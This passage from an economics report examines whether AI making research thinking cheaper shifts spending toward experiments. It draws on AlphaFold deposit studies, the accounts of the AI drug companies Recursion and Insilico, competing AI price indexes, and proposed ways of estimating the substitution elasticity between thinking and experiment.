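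Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins rather than scientists. For each of 530,495 proteins, they calculated the fraction of the chain that AlphaFold 2 predicts with good confidence. They tested whether deposits rose more after 2021 for the well-predicted proteins, allowing for differences such as a protein's length and how much attention it had received before.

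| Change in deposits after 2021 | Fully predicted proteins compared with unpredicted ones | Best-predicted quarter compared with the worst |
|---|---|---|
| All deposits | 41 percent higher | 14 percent higher |
| Further structures of proteins already solved | 64 percent higher | 21 percent higher |

The last column is the more realistic comparison, because AlphaFold predicts most proteins well and few have no usable prediction.

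Neither column measures the growth of the field as a whole. Suppose laboratories run 1,000 experiments a year, half on well-predicted proteins and half on the rest. If they move 85 experiments from the second group to the first, the first group has 41 percent more than the second, but the total is still 1,000. The results of Mohnen and Gans are therefore compatible with the flat total that Hill and Stein found.

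Researchers disagree about what scientists moved towards. Mohnen and Gans found a large increase in structures that show proteins in new states or bound to other molecules, but no increase in first structures of unsolved proteins. The number of first structures for whole protein families fell by 49 percent. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that the share of projects on novel proteins, which had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, stopped falling after AlphaFold 2. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points above its old trend.

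Sun and colleagues follow the whole field over time, so another change around 2021 could have affected their result, although papers that didn't cite AlphaFold show no clear break in the trend. Mohnen and Gans instead compare proteins within the same years, so they miss any effect that all proteins share. The two studies' disagreement matters a great deal for understanding how AI shapes science, but less for budgets, because follow-up structures and first structures both require experiments.

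### From structures to spending

Deposits in 2025 were 44 percent higher than in 2021. If the average cost of a structure fell by 30 percent over the same period, total spending on structures would have stayed about the same. That is plausible because a good starting model makes the data easier to interpret. But the average cost may instead have risen. The electron microscopes used for this work cost millions of dollars, and Mohnen and Gans estimate, on the same full-coverage comparison, that AlphaFold 2 raised deposits from electron microscopy by 68 percent, while its effect on X-ray work was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

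The cost of one structure also varies widely. Mohnen and Gans give a typical range of $100,000 to $300,000. A large American programme that ran until 2017 produced structures for $66,000 to $138,000 each by working at scale, although fewer than 3 percent of the proteins it selected reached the archive.

Even an increase in the number of experiments wouldn't settle whether thinking and experiment are complements. In the CES model, cheaper thinking reduces the number of experiments needed for each unit of research, but it also leads funders to buy more research because research costs less. The number of experiments rises if the elasticity of demand for research is greater than σ. If the demand elasticity is 2 and σ is 1.5, for example, laboratories run more experiments even though experiments take a smaller share of the budget.

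With a fixed budget, the demand elasticity is one, so more experiments at an unchanged price would imply that σ is below one. We don't know that budgets or prices in structural biology stayed fixed after 2021, so we can't infer σ from the deposits. The deposits do show that very good predictions didn't make experiments unnecessary.

### The accounts of two AI drug companies

Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold 2's release, basic research on proteins without an earlier structure grew 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one. They found no such increase in published tests of potential drugs against these proteins, although many people had expected AlphaFold 2 to speed up drug discovery. But drug companies keep many of their tests private, so their accounts are worth checking too.

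Recursion, an American company, uses AI and automated laboratories to find drugs. Its research spending rose from $135 million in 2021 (according to edgar.tools, which compiles company filings) to $475 million in 2025. The table shows the three main parts of this spending, leaving out stock-based pay and the cost of acquired research.

| Recursion's research spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
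| Platform | $97 million | $144 million | $233 million |
| Discovery | $62 million | $70 million | $82 million |
| Clinical | $58 million | $63 million | $81 million |
| Clinical share of the three | 27 percent | 23 percent | 21 percent |

Clinical spending rose by 41 percent in two years, while spending on the platform more than doubled. A merger with another AI drug company, Exscientia, distorts the 2025 figures, but the clinical share of spending was already falling in 2024, when the figures included Exscientia's costs for only the last six weeks of the year.

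The experimental share is harder to work out because platform spending presumably covers both computing and the laboratories that photograph cells in bulk to supply the AI with data, and Recursion doesn't separate the two in this breakdown. If half of discovery spending is experimental, the experimental share of the three categories rose between 2023 and 2025 only if more than about 70 percent of platform spending is experimental. Recursion also spent $71 million in 2025 on work for partners such as Roche and Sanofi, and it records that spending outside its research budget.

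Recursion claims to have replaced much of the laboratory work in its search for new molecules with computation. It reports that its advanced candidates each required about 330 synthesised compounds and 17 months, compared with industry averages of more than 2,500 compounds and 42 months. If every compound costs the same to make and test, that cuts the cost of this stage by 87 percent. The company chose the comparison itself, and it leaves out programmes that failed to produce a candidate. But if the figures are roughly right, better design has substituted for experiments at this stage. Like better prediction of which drugs will work, that could raise the share of the budget that goes to trials.

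Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company listed in Hong Kong, divides its research spending differently.

| Insilico's research spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contractors | $57.1 million (62 percent) | $47.1 million (58 percent) |
| Staff, including stock-based pay | $28.5 million (31 percent) | $29.5 million (36 percent) |
| Other | $6.2 million (7 percent) | $4.8 million (6 percent) |

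Insilico's contractors do both laboratory work and trials, and their bills include the pay of their own scientists. Any computing is presumably in the last row, which would make it a small part of the budget. Spending on contractors fell from $2.00 to $1.60 for each dollar of staff costs. The company attributes the decline to discounts, more efficient use of contractors and the end in 2024 of a mid-stage trial of its lung drug, rentosertib. If one trial can change the ratio this much, two years of accounts are very weak evidence of AI's effect on spending.

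### Separating AI from the ordinary cost of trials

A drug company's trial costs rise as its drugs advance, whether or not it uses AI. Suppose a company without AI spends $50 million a year on discovery and takes one drug through trials at the average costs in the 2016 study by DiMasi and colleagues. If the three phases last one, two and three years, its budget changes as follows.

| Stage | Trial costs per year | Trials' share of the budget |
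|---|---|---|
| Before trials | $0 | 0 |
| Phase I | $25 million | 34 percent |
| Phase II | $29 million | 37 percent |
| Phase III | $85 million | 63 percent |

Someone who saw the same figures at an AI company might conclude that cheap thinking had shifted its spending toward experiments. A fair test of AI's effect would compare the AI company's spending with that of a conventional company that has a similar number of drugs in the same phases.

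Recursion's own drugs are still in early and mid-stage trials, so its clinical share could jump if one of them reaches Phase III. The share has fallen since 2023 because the platform has grown rapidly, and that fall is weak evidence of what will happen once the expensive trials begin.

The timetable of one Insilico drug suggests that experiments are the slow part of drug development. The company found garutadustat, a treatment for inflammatory bowel disease, within 12 months and selected it for development in November 2021. It gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase IIa trial four years later, in December 2025. Faster design shortens only the first part of that process. Slower stages are not necessarily more expensive, though, because a long wait for patients or regulators may cost less than a short, intensive laboratory project.

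### Automated laboratories

A company might invest in an automated laboratory because it has more ideas than it can test, which would fit the view that experiments are the constraint. It might also expect robots to make tests so cheap that they stop being a constraint. Recursion's growing platform budget is consistent with either motive.

After an automated laboratory opens, the experimental share of research spending can rise or fall, depending on how many more tests the company runs. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests a year at $1,000 each, or $10 million, and automation cuts the price to $300. If the company then runs 20,000 tests, its experimental costs fall to $6 million. If it runs 50,000, they rise to $15 million. We can't predict which will happen from the size of the investment alone.

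If all experiments became 40 percent cheaper, as protein production did in OpenAI's project, and the price of thinking stayed the same, an experimental share of 40 percent would fall to 34 percent at σ = 0.5.

Automation can also create a false signal in the accounts. When a robot replaces a technician, labour costs fall and depreciation rises. A statistician who counts all pay as spending on thinking would see a shift towards experiments, even though the robot does the same experimental work the technician did.

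### How much change could we expect by now?

AlphaFold 2 has spread quickly. It has more than 35,000 citations, according to Google DeepMind (2025), and Innovation Growth Lab estimates that about two thirds of the papers that cite it directly use it as a method. Sun and colleagues linked 20.5 percent of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold 2. That share was nearly twice as high in electron microscopy as in X-ray work, but adoption was already levelling off in both.

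Citations are an imperfect measure of use because some scientists mention a tool without relying on it, and others use it without citing it. Hill and Stein's more direct measure is lower, with only about 9 percent of the X-ray structures deposited after the release with a reported starting model having started from an AlphaFold prediction. That average includes the first months, when few people had tried AlphaFold, and excludes other uses, such as choosing which protein to study.

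Adoption at this level would shift spending toward experiments very little. Suppose AlphaFold 2 halved the cost of all the thinking in a fifth of structural biology projects and changed nothing in the others. At σ = 0.5, experiments' share of spending in those projects would rise from 40 to 48.5 percent. If all projects had equal budgets, the share across the whole field would rise only to about 41.7 percent.

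Even that is an overestimate, because predicting a structure is only one part of the thinking in a project. Researchers still have to choose the protein, plan the experiment and interpret the result. If AlphaFold 2 made thinking in the same projects 10 percent cheaper, the field's share would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point, and buying a few electron microscopes could easily hide that rise.

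## How could the shift be tracked as AI spreads?

To track the shift, each field of research would need a record of its spending on people, AI thinking and experiments, with a price index for each. Spending on AI thinking is the hardest to record today, because neither the American business survey nor AI companies' published accounts show it separately.

### A budget record with three lines

| Line | What it includes | What its price index should follow |
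|---|---|---|
| People | Pay, benefits and shares for everyone whose work is thinking | Pay per hour at a constant level of skill |
| AI thinking | Subscriptions, calls to AI models and chips that run research agents | The cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard |
| Experiments | Instruments, materials, facilities, trials, computing for test runs and technicians' bench work | The cost of a fixed set of experiments, such as a sequenced genome or a patient-month in a trial |

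Many accounts divide spending only into labour and everything else, which becomes misleading once AI replaces people. In the earlier example of a California laboratory that replaced over half its payroll with AI, the non-labour share of the budget grew from 59 to 81 percent, but the experimental share rose only from 55 to 57 percent.

Combining people and AI in a single cognition line avoids this error but hides how much the laboratory spends on each. Calculating the effective price of cognition requires that split, because researchers' pay tends to rise while AI gets cheaper.

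The record has to cover each field separately because AI is spreading at different speeds, and because money moving between fields can hide or imitate a shift. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge the use of large language models. In mathematics, the share of preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Such figures are a rough measure of adoption. If cheap thinking causes the shift, the experimental share should rise first in the fields that adopted AI first. (Mathematics can't be part of that comparison, since it has hardly any experiments.)

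### From the record to an elasticity

Two dates in the record are enough to estimate σ with the formula given earlier:

σ = 1 − (change in the log of the share odds) / (change in the log of the relative price of experiments)

Suppose the experimental share rises from 40 to 50 percent while cognition becomes 3 times cheaper and the cost of experiments stays the same. The odds rise 1.5-fold, from 0.67 to 1, so σ is 1 − ln(1.5)/ln(3), or about 0.63. If cognition actually became 13 times cheaper, σ is 1 − ln(1.5)/ln(13), or about 0.84.

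With the number of experiments fixed, unlimited thinking would multiply this field's research by about 5 if σ is 0.63 and by about 130 if σ is 0.84.

Errors in the budget affect the estimate less than errors in the price of thinking. If experiments' final share was 48 or 52 percent instead of 50, the estimate of 0.63 becomes 0.70 or 0.56. As long as thinking became cheaper relative to experiments and nothing else moved the share, a rise in experiments' share implies that σ is below one, however large the price change was.

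### How fast is thinking getting cheaper?

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that AI prices fall 13-fold every year, so a 13-fold fall is not an extreme assumption. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year in games and 16- to 19-fold in mathematics. They fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when AI could first reach a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

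Other methods give much smaller price declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 prices for 3,208 models. When he tracked each model's price over time, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell by about 10 percent a year. When he adjusted for quality, they fell by about half. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models work through problems at greater length and so use more tokens, the chunks of text that sellers charge for.

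Even the quality adjustment is sensitive to the choice of tests. When Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the yearly price change moved by two thirds of his headline estimate.

Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price of AI, adjusted for capability, fell 38.5 percent a year between March 2023 and March 2026. They divided each model's price per token by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so the calculation treats GPT-5 as only 15 percent better.

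Cunningham and colleagues treat the same index as a logarithm. In their model, each extra point makes a unit of research inference worth 16 to 35 percent more, so 20 extra points make it worth between 20 and 400 times as much. They warn that this estimate is out of date and combines results from two studies. But whether one divides by the score or exponentiates it matters more than any detail of the price data.

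The three-line record shows how this disagreement affects σ. Suppose a field's budget changes as follows over three years.

| | Start | Three years later | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $50 million | $36 million | 10 percent higher |
| AI thinking | $10 million | $24 million | Depends on the index |
| Experiments | $40 million | $60 million | None |

The experimental share again rises from 40 to 50 percent. To find the change in the price of cognition, we average the logarithms of the two price changes, weighting each by its average share of cognition spending. That is 72 percent for people and 28 percent for AI. (A real record would update the weights every year.)

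| Index for the price of AI | Fall in the price of AI | Fall in the price of cognition | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 2,200-fold | 8.3-fold | 0.81 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 8.9-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.27 |
| Bontadini and colleagues, adjusted for capability | 4.3-fold | 1.4-fold | Below zero |
| Zhu, same models over time | 1.3-fold | 1.02-fold | Below zero |

σ can't be negative, so on the last two indexes cheaper thinking can't explain the whole rise, and we would have to look for other causes, such as harder questions or new regulations. On the other two indexes, thinking and experiment are complements, but they could be anything from strong to fairly weak complements.

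The separate lines also show how spending shifts between AI and people within cognition, which a single cognition line would hide. Spending on AI rises from 20 to 67 cents for every dollar spent on people, while AI gets cheaper relative to people on every index in the table. AI and human thinking are therefore substitutes in this field, with an elasticity, τ, of about 1.2 on the first index and 1.5 on the second.

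Even a perfect index of AI prices would miss the saving when AI first takes over a task from a person. Suppose a statistician charges $500 for an analysis, and a new AI model can do it for $5. The price of that analysis has fallen 100-fold, although neither the statistician's pay nor the price of any existing model has changed.

The best way to track the shift would be to price research thinking tasks directly. Each field could choose a few dozen typical tasks, such as designing an assay or finding the error in a dataset, and record every six months the lowest cost of completing each one, whether by human or AI. The cost should include failed attempts and human help. OpenAI reports that over half of the 4- to 8-hour tasks its agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention, so the price of the AI alone would understate the cost.

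### What AI companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues would most like AI companies to release figures on how research spending divides between people, data, experimental compute and research inference, and how fast each grows.

| Input | What is public | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| People | Total staff, including people who do no research | Numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate |
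| Experimental compute | Its share of research computing at a few companies | Spending by area of research over time |
| Research inference | No data | Spending by area of research over time |
| Price of all inputs together | No suitable index | Yearly research spending, with an index that each company builds for itself |

The shares matter because they determine how much total research effort has grown. Suppose people and experimental compute triple in a year while research inference grows 100-fold. If inference makes up 1 percent of spending, research effort grows about 3.1-fold. If it makes up 10 percent, effort grows about 4.3-fold.

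The available clues about research inference show its growth but not its share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share can't have been above 1 percent, but the final one could be anything from a fraction of a percent to most of the total. A blog post by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of spending, in which the median researcher's use of agents, at list prices, rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and $600 by late August.

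Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July began when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. A company could treat the date its researchers get a new model as a natural experiment, because good AI thinking becomes cheaper for them that day while the price of a test run stays the same. If thinking and experiment are complements, requests for experimental compute should rise over the following weeks, even if the company can't immediately supply more.

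AI companies also need a separate price index for each use of their chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Since mostly the same chips supply both, running an agent became roughly 1.8 times cheaper relative to a unit of raw computing, before counting any improvement in the models. Experiments that consist mainly of running models would have become cheaper too, so the cost of agents would have fallen less relative to those experiments.

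### Randomised teams and surveys of managers

An experiment can separate σ from changes in what researchers need, which budget data can't do. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress.

Suppose both inputs have equal weight, and some teams get four times the usual amount of one or both. The table shows the predicted research effort, scaled so that an ordinary team's effort is 1.

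| Team | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labour and computing | 1 | 1 |
| Four times the labour | 1.6 | 2 |
| Four times the computing | 1.6 | 2 |
| Four times both | 4 | 4 |

At σ = 0.5, extra computing raises an ordinary team's effort by 60 percent and a labour-rich team's by 150 percent. At σ = 1, it doubles effort for both teams. Researchers can therefore test for complementarity by checking whether computing brings a larger percentage gain to teams with more labour.

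Such an experiment is expensive, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing the extra people with AI labour. This is cheaper and more directly tests what happens when AI makes thinking abundant. One difficulty is that teams in one company share ideas, so a team given extra labour may also help the others. Another is that a trial of a few weeks would measure the short-run elasticity, because researchers would not yet have had time to invent methods that need fewer test runs.

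The cheapest proposal is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with twice as much of both. The last answer shows how quickly returns to research effort diminish, and σ can then be estimated from the other two.

Doubling one input is too small a change to reveal much about σ. Suppose a manager expects 20 percent more progress from doubling either input alone and 50 percent more from doubling both. These answers imply a σ of 0.63. If the first answer were 22 percent instead, σ would be 0.90, and no manager can judge progress that finely. Questions about a tenfold increase would distinguish between values of σ much better, as the table shows for inputs of equal weight.

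| σ | Research effort with twice the thinking | With ten times the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 |

Managers have no experience of a tenfold increase in researchers, so their answers would be less well informed. But managers whose teams already run many agents may soon have some experience of one, which is a reason to repeat the survey every year.

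### Earlier tests based on income shares

Economists have used shares of income in a similar way. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus asked whether computers would eventually make economic growth accelerate without limit. That requires information technology to be a good substitute for other inputs, so he looked for signs of substitution in economic data, such as capital's share of income rising towards 100% and productivity growth speeding up.

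Most of his tests came out negative. A few trends, including a rise in capital's share, were moving towards a singularity, but so slowly that it would be many decades away at the earliest. His test relied on the price of computing, which had been falling steeply for decades. The experimental share approaches the same question from the other side, because it follows the input that is not getting cheaper.

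Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking AI's rental price, the cost of using it for a year, alongside the comparison of income shares described earlier. They expect the price to change before the income shares do, because companies need time to reorganise their work.

Their early results for older technology suggest that it and other inputs are complements. They estimated how shares of costs respond to prices, using data on nine industries in 12 countries, excluding software. If information technology becomes 10 percent cheaper, labour's share of costs rises by about 4 percent relative to the technology's share. The share of buildings and other machinery rises by about the same amount, which is the closest available parallel to a shift from thinking towards instruments. However, the data end in 2019 and describe production in general rather than research.

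They also explain why one elasticity is not enough when there are three or more inputs. A fall in the price of AI can change the ratio of experiments to AI by a different percentage than an equal rise in the price of experiments, because the laboratory also adjusts how many people it uses. A record should therefore show both the ratio and which price moved.

National accounts usually treat payments for cloud services as a running cost, so AI that companies rent isn't counted in AI's measured share. Bontadini and colleagues show that this lowers the estimated elasticity, which would make AI and labour look less substitutable than they are.

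Chips that a company owns need care too. Their yearly cost should include the value they lose as better chips appear. If a chip costs $30,000, wears out by 20 percent a year and loses another 25 percent to falling prices, and investors want a 5 percent return, a year's use costs half the purchase price, or $15,000. (The main formula in the draft by Bontadini and colleagues subtracts the rate at which prices fall, but the derivation in their footnote implies adding it.)

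### Which sources to watch

The fastest sources are mostly the least reliable. The table lists the sources by speed and ranks how reliably each indicates the experimental share, from 1 (best) to 5.

| Source | Delay | Reliability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting times for shared instruments | Days, if the facility publishes its bookings | 5 | Breakdowns and staff shortages also lengthen queues. |
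| Equipment sales | One to three months | 4 | Hospitals and factories buy many of the same machines. |
| Company filings | About six weeks after a quarter, two to three months after a year | 2 | They rarely separate thinking from experiments. |
| Grant budgets | None at the start of a grant, up to five years by its end | 3 | They are plans, and may leave out buildings and shared equipment. |
| National surveys | Almost two years | 1 | Definitions change, and AI services have no category. |

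Figures on AI companies can be available quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending for the third quarter of 2026 that came out on 18 November, seven weeks after the quarter ended. An estimate of Broadcom's AI chip sales took only five weeks. Sales figures need a price index because computing power per chip can change. In the Broadcom estimate, the number of chips rose by about 65 percent in a quarter, but their total computing power doubled.

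National surveys are much slower. NCSES scheduled its 2024 business figures for release on 29 October 2026, 22 months after that year ended. But these surveys have by far the best coverage, and researchers with an approved proposal can use individual companies' answers at secure data centres. They could then compare the same companies over time, which removes the effect of money moving between industries. The cheapest improvement would be to add a category for AI services to the government's questions about business research costs.

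Waiting times are worth collecting despite their low rank, because they can reveal rationing that doesn't show up in budgets. Facilities should record how many hours of facility time approved projects are waiting for, rather than the number of applications. AI makes applications easier to write, so their number could rise even if researchers don't need more experiments.

### What would count for and against complementarity

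The criteria are best set before the data arrive, because almost any change in a budget can be plausibly explained afterwards. Suppose a typical field starts by spending 40 percent of its budget on experiments, and cognition then becomes 3 times cheaper relative to experiments over at least three years. A margin of 5 percentage points either way allows for ordinary noise.

| Observation | How to read it |
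|---|---|
| The share reaches 45 percent or more in most fields, and rises first where researchers adopted AI first. | Supports complementarity, with σ at about 0.8 or below. |
| The share stays between 35 and 45 percent, and laboratories can buy as many experiments as they want. | Counts against strong complementarity, since σ = 0.5 predicts 54 percent. It can't distinguish weak complements from weak substitutes. |
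| The share falls to 35 percent or less in most fields. | Counts against complementarity, with σ at about 1.2 or above. |
| The share stays flat, but queues for instruments lengthen and rental prices rise. | Weak support for complementarity, because rationing may be holding the share down. |
| The share stays flat or falls, and instruments stand idle. | Counts against complementarity, unless funders have cut running costs. |

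All of these readings need data from more than one field, because the experimental share of American particle physics moved by more than 15 percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI. Fields with little AI use are a useful comparison, since a rise that also appears there probably has another cause.

Several observations that will attract attention are uninformative:

- Spending on AI services grows, or computing takes up more of an AI company's budget. Both can happen at any σ.
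- Laboratories run more experiments. Cheaper research may simply have led funders to buy more of it.
- The share jumps after a new building, a large clinical trial or a change in accounting rules.
- The share stays flat before the effective price of cognition has fallen much. If that price falls by 20 percent, even σ = 0.5 predicts a rise of less than 3 points.

Researchers also need to choose the price index before they see the budgets. Otherwise, they can get almost any σ below one from the same rise in experiments' share of spending. They should report estimates for at least two indexes, one based on test scores and one on the cost of completed tasks. If cognition is getting cheaper relative to experiments on both indexes, a rising share supports complementarity even when the two values of σ are far apart. If the cost of completed tasks hasn't fallen, the share isn't enough to settle the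 question yet.
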